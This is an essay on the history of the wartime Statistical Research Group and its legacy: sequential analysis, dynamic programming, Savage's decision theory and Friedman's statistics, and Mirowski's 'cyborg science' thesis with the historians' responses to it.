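$$L(y)=l(y)+\alpha\left[\int_0^{y-s}L(y-x)\,dF(x)+L(0)\,\big(1-F(y-s)\big)\right].$$

Here $l(y)$ is the expected cost in the present period, $F(x)$ is the probability that demand is at most $x$, and $\alpha$ discounts future costs. The integral covers demands that leave more than $s$ in stock. After any larger demand the manager reorders up to $S$, so the cost is $L(0)$, the same as with empty shelves. The structure resembles the inspector's problem, with the choice to reorder or wait replacing the choice to stop or sample again.

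In their 1951 paper, they assumed a two-bin policy, looked only for the best $S$ and $s$, and gave no worked numerical example. Jacob Wolfowitz, another SRG veteran, extended the analysis with Aryeh Dvoretzky and Jack Kiefer to cases where the distribution of demand is unknown. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that the two-bin policy is optimal under fairly general assumptions about costs.

Pierre Massé had reached much the same mathematics without help from the SRG. He was a hydroelectric engineer in France, where coal was very scarce in the first months of the war. Releasing water from a reservoir saved coal immediately, but keeping it back might save more later. The choice was hardest at the end of summer. A wet autumn followed in three years out of four, and a full reservoir would then waste the rain, but in the fourth year an empty one could mean a shortage.

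Massé's rule was to release more water as long as the coal saved by the last unit released exceeded the expected saving from keeping it. He calculated the expected saving by working backwards month by month from a future date, using probabilities for rainfall and demand. He devised the method in 1940 and described it in full in 1944, unaware of Wald's work. As of 1950, Arrow and his colleagues had not seen Massé's studies.

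Klein compares Massé and Wald in detail, without trying to settle who came first. Both men were trying to economise on scarce goods for a state at war, with no market price to guide them. Her comparison shows that the SRG was not the only source of recursive planning, though it may still have been the source of the American version. In his 1957 presidential address to the Econometric Society, Arrow credited both men with explicitly recognising the principle behind such problems.

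### Bellman's gold mines

The mathematician Richard Bellman saw how general the procedure was and called it dynamic programming. Edwin Paxson, an acquaintance from the wartime panel who had once complained to Weaver about a gunsight, was now at RAND and helped by suggesting that Bellman work on decisions with many stages.

In Bellman's best-known example, a miner has one delicate machine and two mines, containing amounts $x$ and $y$ of gold. In the first mine the machine has a probability $p_1$ of extracting a fraction $r_1$ of the gold and surviving. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks for good. The second mine has its own $p_2$ and $r_2$. If $f(x,y)$ is the most gold the miner can expect, then

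$$f(x,y)=\max\begin{cases}p_1\,[\,r_1x+f((1-r_1)x,\;y)\,]\\ p_2\,[\,r_2y+f(x,\;(1-r_2)y)\,]\end{cases}$$

Klein (2007) explains in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* that the mines were a cover story that could pass security clearance. The machine stood for a bomber with an atomic bomb, and the gold stood for damage to two targets.

Suppose each mine holds 100 ounces. The first yields half its gold with probability 0.8, and the second yields 30 per cent with probability 0.9. The immediate expected gain is 40 ounces from the first mine and 27 from the second, so a greedy miner would start with the first. But using the first mine and then the second gives $40+0.8\times27=61.6$ ounces, while the reverse order gives $27+0.9\times40=63$. Both orders leave the same gold in the ground and the same chance of a working machine, so nothing later can change the comparison.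 Bellman's rule is to choose the mine with the highest ratio of expected gain to the probability of losing the machine, which here is 200 for the first mine and 270 for the second.

Bellman's general principle is that, whatever the first decision was, the later ones must be the best possible from the state it produced. The solution is therefore a policy, which prescribes an action for every state. The Air Force had more use for a policy than for the value of $f$. In his first public paper on the theory, in 1952, Bellman acknowledged its close relation to Wald's sequential analysis and to the work of Arrow and his colleagues. His statement, along with the similarity of the equations, is evidence that the theory grew out of the SRG's work.

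His story about the name is less reliable. He recalled choosing "dynamic programming" to hide his mathematics from a Secretary of Defense called Wilson, who hated the word "research". But Charles Wilson took office in January 1953, after the name had appeared in print.

Klein also follows inventory research into macroeconomics. In a Navy-funded project at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani, John Muth and Herbert Simon assumed that costs were quadratic, which let a planner replace the distribution of future demand with its expected value. Muth formulated "rational expectations" in the context of that project, and Robert Lucas and others later built on it. By then Wald's influence was remote, and other people had contributed most of the important ideas.

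### Savage and Friedman on utility

Milton Friedman studied statistics under Hotelling in 1933 and attended Neyman's lectures in Washington in 1937, where his questions about sampling incomes cheaply led Neyman to write a paper in reply. Leonard Savage had been von Neumann's assistant at Princeton in 1941–42. The two met at the SRG around 1943, wrote several of its reports together, and in 1948 published *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*.

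Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although both lose money on average. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in 1944 that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Friedman and Savage asked what shape of utility curve could explain why the same person would buy both. They proposed a curve that gets flatter as income rises from a low level, steeper through the middle range and flatter again at the top.

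Suppose a dollar near someone's present wealth is worth one unit of utility. Losing \$10,000 in a fire takes away 20,000 units, because each further dollar lost hurts more. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000, the risk amounts to 20 units, so a \$15 premium is worth paying to avoid an expected loss of \$10. Winning \$10,000 adds 30,000 units, perhaps because it lifts the winner into a higher social class. A 1 in 20,000 chance of winning is then worth 1.5 units, so a \$1 ticket is worth buying even though it returns only 50 cents on average. At still higher levels of wealth, each extra dollar adds less and less utility, which explains why lotteries offer several large prizes instead of one gigantic one.

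Friedman and Savage argued that people choose as if they did these sums, just as an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the ball's path. Friedman used the same comparison in his 1953 essay on economic method. Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that, by their theory, a person in the middle of the curve's steep part would gladly toss a coin for wealth or poverty, which hardly anyone would do. He proposed instead that the location of the curve's bends depends on each person's customary wealth.

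The expected-utility theory in the 1948 paper came from Princeton, but Friedman and Savage began working together at the SRG and probably had many of their discussions there. Teira cites the statistician Dennis Lindley, who thought that Savage's ideas on utility and probability owed much to his debates with Friedman.

### Savage's departure from Wald

In 1951 Savage still admired the minimax rule and considered it the only one as general as Bayes's of 1763. In his own theory, published in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he instead followed the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and treated probability as a person's degree of confidence, which we can infer from choices. Suppose someone can choose to win \$100 either if a lot is bad or if a coin lands heads. If they prefer the first option, they consider a bad lot more probable than heads.

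Savage began with acts, each of which has a definite consequence in every state of the world. His main axioms require that

- a person can rank all acts consistently;
- if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states don't affect the choice between them (the "sure-thing principle");
- the ranking of consequences does not depend on the state in which they occur;
- the event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

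With some technical conditions, these imply that the person acts as if maximising $\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$ over the available acts $f$, for a unique probability $P$ and a utility $u$ that is unique up to its zero point and unit. Savage derived both the probability and the utility from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given.

The French economist Maurice Allais tried to refute the sure-thing principle with a problem he put to Savage at a Paris colloquium in May 1952, which Friedman, Arrow and Massé also attended. In Savage's version, one first chooses between \$500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of \$2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of \$500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of \$500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of \$2,500,000. Savage was first inclined to take the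 certain sum in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. But if 100 lottery tickets decide the outcome, 89 of them pay the same under both options in each choice. On the other 11, both choices offer either \$500,000 on every ticket or \$2,500,000 on ten and nothing on one. Savage decided that he had made a mistake and changed his second answer, while Allais thought the axiom was wrong.

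Personal probability also undermines part of the reasoning behind sequential analysis. Wald's error probabilities depend on the plan for stopping. For a Bayesian, the probability that a lot is bad depends on the prior probability and the likelihood ratio, not on why the inspector stopped. George Barnard told Savage this in 1952, and Savage thought it scandalously wrong, but ten years later he could hardly believe that anyone resisted it. On this view, Captain Schuyler's officer was free to stop whenever the evidence satisfied him, provided he reported all of it.

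In the second half of his book, Savage hoped to use personal probability to justify established methods, including minimax. He admitted in the preface to the second edition that the attempt had failed.

Friedman said in his 1998 memoirs that Savage's idea that the role of statistics is to resolve disagreements among people had influenced his 1953 essay. Teira points out that the essay does not credit Savage with this idea and that Friedman rarely used Bayesian methods. Even if Savage did influence the essay, he made little difference to how Friedman analysed data.

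### Friedman's alloys

Before the war, Hotelling had made Friedman wary of mistaking a return toward the average for a real trend. Extreme results are partly luck, so the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992), Friedman was still finding the same mistake in comparisons of national productivity.

At the SRG, Friedman learned to distrust regression for another reason. While advising on heat-resistant alloys for aircraft engines, he fitted a formula relating the composition of existing alloys to how long they lasted under test, then used it to design two new ones. According to the appendix on the episode in Friedman and Schwartz's *Alternative Approaches to Analyzing Economic Data* (1991), the formula predicted that the new alloys would last several hundred hours at high temperature, but they broke far sooner.

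Teschler (2009), in *The Statistics of Dumb Mistakes*, a trade-magazine editorial, gives more exact figures. The new alloys were predicted to last about 200 hours, compared with about 20 for earlier alloys, but lasted less than 3 in the laboratory. Teschler names no source, so the figures are best treated as approximate. He also links the story to the misuse of significance tests, but the alloys failed for a different reason. A formula can fit existing alloys and still be badly wrong about a new mixture. Searching for the mixture with the highest predicted life makes this worse, because it favours mixtures whose strength the formula overestimates.

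Friedman concluded that a regression's good fit to the data used to estimate it is a poor reason to trust its projections, especially if the regression is complicated. In 1991 he used the story against the econometricians David Hendry and Neil Ericsson, who had criticised his and Anna Schwartz's work on the demand for money in Britain. He and Schwartz defended combining regressions with other kinds of evidence, such as historical records, and testing the results on data not used to produce them.

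## Why does Mirowski count the group among the roots of cyborg science, and what do other historians say?

SRG members took specific methods, such as stopping rules and planning in stages, into peacetime. Mirowski makes the larger claim that military research changed how economists understood an economy, and that the SRG was one of the places where the change began.

### What is a cyborg science?

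A cyborg, or cybernetic organism, is part living thing and part machine. The word comes from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, in which a system keeps adjusting its behaviour in response to the results. Mirowski applies "cyborg" to a family of fields that includes cybernetics, computer science, artificial intelligence, game theory and operations research. The sociologist Kieran Healy, in *Philip Mirowski's Machine Dreams*, picks out five marks of such a field from the book's opening chapter:

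- The computer is its central object, as a source of metaphors, a research tool and sometimes the product of the research.
- The line between the natural and the social, or the human and the inhuman, blurs.
- The line between reality and simulation blurs too. In war games, people at first played each other, then played through a computer, and finally left the playing to programs.
- Its ideas of order and disorder come from thermodynamics, the physics of heat. One example is the use of entropy, a measure of disorder, as a template for describing information.
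- "Information", "memory" and "computation" become physical concepts that natural scientists use in explanations.

The SRG had no computer, but Mirowski includes it in his history because he counts operations research among the cyborg sciences. That category is very broad. In *These agents aren't rational* (Times Higher Education, 2003), the economist Paul Ormerod thought "cyborg" was a nice conceit that Mirowski had perhaps not established as clearly as he hoped.

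### From physics to operations research

Before *Machine Dreams*, Mirowski wrote a history of neoclassical economics, which explains prices and behaviour as the result of agents optimising under constraints. He argued that its founders in the 1870s and 1880s had copied the physics of their time. They put "utility" where physicists had potential energy, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in his review, *Machine Dreams* (London Review of Books, 2002). Mirowski told the historian of economics D. Wade Hands in *JHET Interviews* (2025) that he first intended *Machine Dreams* as a sequel. Physics had changed dramatically in the twentieth century while price theory seemed to have stood still, and he wanted to know how the newer science had reached economists.

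Mirowski's explanation begins with a failed project of the 1930s, in which Harold Hotelling, who later recruited the core of the SRG, and Henry Schultz of Chicago tried to derive demand curves from neoclassical theory and find them in data. According to Mirowski's account, quoted in a review for the Mises Institute, Schultz spent a decade on the search and reported in 1938 that it had gone badly. In Mirowski's view, economists learned their new physics during the war through operations research, which he described to Hands as "little more than the imposition of physical and statistical models" on the conduct of war.

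William Thomas disputes the claim of imposition. In *Negotiating Expertise*, on the CASTAC blog, he summarises the finding of his book *Rational Action* (2015) that formal models carried little authority of their own with either scientists or the people they advised. He quotes the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who said in 1953 that operational research was not a matter of a bright scientist "telling the experts what to do". The experts Blackett meant were the officers. Scientists clarified the officers' reasons for a decision, checked the logic and collected data, and the officers could usually judge for themselves whether this helped. Thomas reads the SRG's gun comparison the same way.

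Thomas gives a different account of what the SRG's projects had in common. He notes that one of the group's lunchtime puzzles was to find which of twelve coins differs in weight from the rest, and whether it is heavier or lighter, in three weighings on a two-pan balance. There are 24 possible answers and only 27 possible sequences of results, so each weighing must be chosen carefully. Weighing four coins against four leaves eight possible answers whatever the result. The second weighing must then leave no more than three, and the choice of coins for it depends on the result of the first. Thomas sees the same concern in the theory of air combat and in sequential analysis, where the mathematician's job is to work out which observation to make next when observations are scarce.

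Thomas's evidence concerns the war more than what followed. Officers may have made the final decisions while the economists working with them learned a new way of thinking. On the CASTAC blog, Thomas says he is also criticizing a broader view among historians that abstraction gave social scientists an air of objectivity, and he quotes Theodore Porter for this view. He credits Mirowski with raising the question of how the wartime work affected later economics, and considers it still open.

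Judy Klein asks how mathematicians and engineers came to think like economists, whereas Mirowski and others ask how economists came to depend on mathematics. She calls her study the "dual" of theirs, after the theorems in geometry that remain true when "point" and "line" are swapped. She answers that armed services, with no market prices to guide them, paid mathematicians to work out what to do with shells, spare parts or bombs, and above all to save time, since the enemy was improving its weapons too. Klein points out that applied mathematicians in the Soviet Union developed remarkably similar methods in the 1950s and 1960s. This similarity is hard to explain by anything specific to American economics departments, and it supports her emphasis on the military's needs as a client.

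She accepts that economics changed, citing Roger Backhouse's count that the share of theoretical articles in the *American Economic Review* using algebra rose from 25 per cent in 1940 to 80 per cent in 1960. According to her project summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Protocols of War and the Driving Force of Modeling Strategy*, military needs steered mathematicians towards economic thinking, and economists then took up the resulting mathematics. This is compatible with much of Mirowski's story, but "physics" is a poor name for what economists learned at the SRG, because Wald's problem was how to economise on shells and he solved it with probability theory.

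### Three schools and three wartime employers

In a 1998 paper, Hands and Mirowski argued that formal price theory had three distinct versions in the 1950s, belonging to Chicago, the Cowles Commission and MIT. The Cowles Commission, a research institute for mathematical economics, was based in Chicago from 1939 but quarrelled with Friedman and his colleagues in the university's economics department, and eventually moved to Yale. Hands and Mirowski thought that neoclassical economics beat its rivals because it came in several versions, whereas philosophers of science usually expect a research programme to win because its members agree.

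In *Machine Dreams* Mirowski added that the leading figures of all three schools had worked in operations research and received lavish military support throughout their careers. He told Hands that he considered this argument important and that reviewers had paid it little attention.

Mirowski discusses the SRG in a section of his fourth chapter entitled "SRG, RAND, Rad Lab", straight after one on Hotelling and Schultz. The three names follow the order in which he usually lists the schools, which implies that the SRG belongs with Chicago, RAND with Cowles, and the Radiation Laboratory, a wartime radar centre, with MIT. Individual careers support each pairing. Friedman, Stigler, Savage and Wallis all went on to teach at Chicago, and Wallis became dean of its business school. Tjalling Koopmans, the research director at Cowles, signed a contract with RAND in January 1949 to work on the theory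 of resource allocation. Paul Samuelson of MIT worked at the Radiation Laboratory towards the end of the war.

The SRG may have reunited part of the Chicago school without doing much to create it. According to a book chapter published by O'Reilly, Wallis had formed lifelong relationships with Friedman and Stigler as a graduate student at Chicago before the war. The SRG recruited through personal acquaintance. Savage is the main exception, since he and Friedman met at the SRG.

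A few famous men also may not represent the whole Chicago school. The historian Beatrice Cherrier, in *A Preliminary History of Economics at MIT, 1940-1972*, complains that histories of Chicago economics long consisted of Friedman for macroeconomics and Stigler for microeconomics. More recent research covers the business and law schools and has found a greater variety of beliefs. Wallis's deanship links the SRG to the business school too, but this variety makes it harder to trace the whole Chicago school to one wartime office.

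Judged by ideas rather than people, the SRG's strongest link is to Cowles. Wald had worked briefly for the commission before the war, and after the war Arrow, a Cowles economist, helped to develop Wald's decision theory at RAND. Friedman made little use of that theory. Mirowski's pairing is therefore a better guide to careers than to doctrines.

The dates also cause some difficulty. RAND began only after the war, so Cowles's "wartime" experience of operations research came largely during the Cold War. Mirowski did his most intensive archival research on Cowles, using papers from Yale and RAND, and his evidence is probably fullest there. *Cold War Rationality*, a working group at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, starts its period in August 1945, when the SRG's work was nearly over. But the working group was studying the heyday of a mixture of game theory, operations research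 and Bayesian decision theory, and that mixture could have had earlier roots.

### Wiener, Weaver and an imaginary computer

The best evidence for a direct connection between the SRG and cybernetics is that Warren Weaver, who set up the group, also ran the fire-control section that Wiener worked for under contract. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim where the plane will be when the shell arrives. Wiener noticed that the irregularities in a plane's path come from the pilot, who constantly corrects for the plane's delayed response, much as an automatic control device would. He therefore treated pilot and plane as a single feedback system, part human and part machine, and cybernetics grew out of this work.

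Weaver's section did not renew Wiener's contract because it did not find the work practical enough. Mirowski also calls Wiener's "cyborg brainchild" a failure by 1943, in a passage from his book that appears in *Economics Becomes a Cyborg Science*, a reader's online collection of excerpts. Weaver paid for both the beginnings of cybernetics and the SRG, which is a real institutional link, but he kept only the SRG. Thomas takes Wiener's failure as a sign that the panel valued a usable contribution to the war, with the time, data and staff available, over mathematical elegance.

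Wiener's time as a consultant to the SRG adds little to this, because the group's best-known work does not use his theory of feedback. In sequential analysis, the inspector responds to each result, which may sound like feedback, but the inspector's decisions do not change the shells the way a pilot's corrections change the path of a plane.

Weaver's report of January 1946 is more suggestive. He imagined a colonel choosing a new radar bombsight for development. The colonel ought to consider the accuracy of bombing, the nature of the targets, supplies in each theatre of war, the training of bombardiers, the enemy's fighters and the time available, but nobody can know all of this. Weaver then described a "Tactical-Strategic Computer" whose operator would enter the variables that affect a mission. The machine would use prevailing assumptions about how missions work to calculate the effect of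 each choice. It might even try every combination to find the best.

Weaver, who headed the panel that oversaw the SRG, was imagining a machine that would work through military decisions within months of the war's end. He was also drawing on Cunningham's theory of air combat, which had been the SRG's first assignment. This is good evidence that Mirowski's theme was present among the group's patrons. It is weaker evidence about the group itself, because Weaver was not a member and presented the machine as utopian. Thomas also reads the passage differently, arguing that Weaver did not think mathematics could guarantee the best result. People would compare the bombsights anyway, "either by analysis, or magic, or blind guess", and Weaver wanted them to see what their assumptions implied and where further testing would matter. Thomas finds in the archives that the founders of systems analysis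 at RAND had the same modest aim, although historians often describe their work as an attempt at a science of warfare.

Klein's comparison of the SRG with RAND shows how much the computer later added. The SRG's sequential test was a fixed procedure, definite enough for engineers to build into an elaborate adding machine. The inspector entered each new result, but mathematicians had chosen the limits beforehand, and a printed table could have done the same job. At RAND in the later 1950s, the computer often searched for the best policy itself, and its capacity influenced how mathematicians formulated problems.

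### What economists left out

Von Neumann is the hero of *Machine Dreams*. Mirowski divides von Neumann's economic thought into three phases and places game theory in the second. In the third, von Neumann turned to automata, abstract machines that move from one state to another by fixed rules. Healy explains that a player's strategy then becomes a stored program. Game theorists had assumed a complete list of possible strategies, but Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of proof and computation made such a list implausible.

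Mirowski thinks economists in the 1950s could have followed von Neumann in this direction. Most instead followed Cowles towards abstract proof. The showpiece was Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu's proof that a competitive economy, as they defined it, has a set of prices at which all markets balance. The proof does not require anyone to be able to calculate those prices. Economists began to describe people as information processors, but they kept the rational individual with fixed preferences at the centre of their theory. Mirowski regards the result as incoherent, because a perfectly rational agent would have to solve problems that no computer can.

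Mirowski would prefer to treat markets as automata and leave human psychology open. One of his favourite pieces of evidence is Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder's simulation of a double auction, in which buyers and sellers name prices at the same time. The simulated traders chose prices at random, subject only to simple budget constraints. The market was on average as efficient as one with business students trading, so the rules of the auction must have produced much of the efficiency. The simulation shows that Mirowski's programme is worth pursuing, but it cannot show that economists of the 1950s were wrong to choose another.

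The game theorist Ken Binmore rejected Mirowski's argument about computability in a 2004 review, which Vienneau (2007) quotes. Physicists also use models whose solutions no computer can calculate exactly, because such models are manageable approximations to the world. Binmore argued that Mirowski's standard would require us to give up calculus as well. This is a good defence of a model that only describes where prices end up. It works less well if economists also say that people reach those prices by calculating, because then it matters whether anyone could do the calculation.

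The SRG has only a small part in this dispute. Wald's tests come with simple instructions an inspector can follow, but his general theory of decision functions compares every possible rule and is much closer to the Cowles approach.

### Artificial intelligence as an offshoot

Mirowski extended his account to artificial intelligence in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (2003), a review of Pamela McCorduck's popular history of the field, first published in 1979. McCorduck wrote that the ancient dream of building thinking machines became a science at a summer conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and that the field did not originate in practical problems. Mirowski replied that it had split off from operations research.

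He argued that by the mid-1950s operations researchers were in danger of becoming minor specialists, on a level with accountants. They could solve well-defined problems, but generals and chief executives mostly faced ill-defined ones. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell proposed a new discipline for the ill-defined problems, which they called "complex information processing". They left it unclear whether their programs were meant to replace people or assist them, which let them appeal to both psychologists and paying clients.

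Mirowski's best evidence comes from the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon wrote in 1987 that the field's history went back almost to the beginnings of operations research, and that the two had separated only after about 1960. J. C. Shaw, who wrote an early theorem-proving program with Newell and Simon, told McCorduck in 1975 that he had seen artificial intelligence as a way past the limits of operations research, but she left the remark out of her book. Mirowski also has circumstantial evidence. Early researchers often worked in business schools and relied on military money, and their programs searched trees of possible moves much as game theorists did. He also attributes the field's slow start in Britain to British operations research being low-tech, but he compares only two countries, which differed in many other ways.

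The argument is persuasive about Simon, Newell and Shaw, but it concerns RAND, where they developed their program and where a team for "Applied Robotology" had met in 1950. Mirowski does not mention the SRG in the article. The group belongs to the early history of the parent field, but none of his evidence connects Columbia to the first programs.

### The reviews and Mirowski's reply

Reviewers admired the book's scale but often struggled with it. In *Machine Dreams* (2002), Warren Samuels thought the book impossible to summarise and criticise adequately in a short review. His praise for Mirowski's brilliance carries slightly less weight because he had taught Mirowski the history of economics at Michigan State. In *Mirowski's Machine Dreams* (2003), Alexander Field called the book serious scholarship but also saw "unresolved tensions" in it. Ormerod found that the volume of material sometimes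 hid the main themes.

The most searching criticism concerns Mirowski's method. MacKenzie compared the book to Whig history, which presents the past as progress towards present wisdom, except that Mirowski's history leads to a gigantic error. A historian who already believes that economics went wrong may be too quick to identify where it happened. MacKenzie checked for this problem in the area he knew best, the work of Simon, and concluded that Mirowski's opinions had not seriously damaged the history there. He also noted that Mirowski had not systematically interviewed his subjects, although many were alive. Friedman lived until 2006 and could have answered questions about the SRG.

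Healy found the account of military funding and of the importance of operations research most convincing, though he suspected the funding story was the least original part of the book. He thought Mirowski had shown how often work that began as a military problem appeared in economics journals with no mention of its origin. He reserved judgement on the attack on economic theory.

Mirowski accepts some of the complaints about emphasis. He told Hands that the story of the computer "tended to swamp" his arguments about physics and the three schools, and that he may have let von Neumann's career sidetrack him. But he does not accept that he oversold the computer's importance for economics, which he recalls as the typical response of neoclassical economists. Two decades later he feels "a bit vindicated". Economists depend on computers far more than they did in 2002, but this does not show that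 they have accepted von Neumann's view of markets. Mirowski says in the same interview that they have mostly ignored his own theory of markets as automata.
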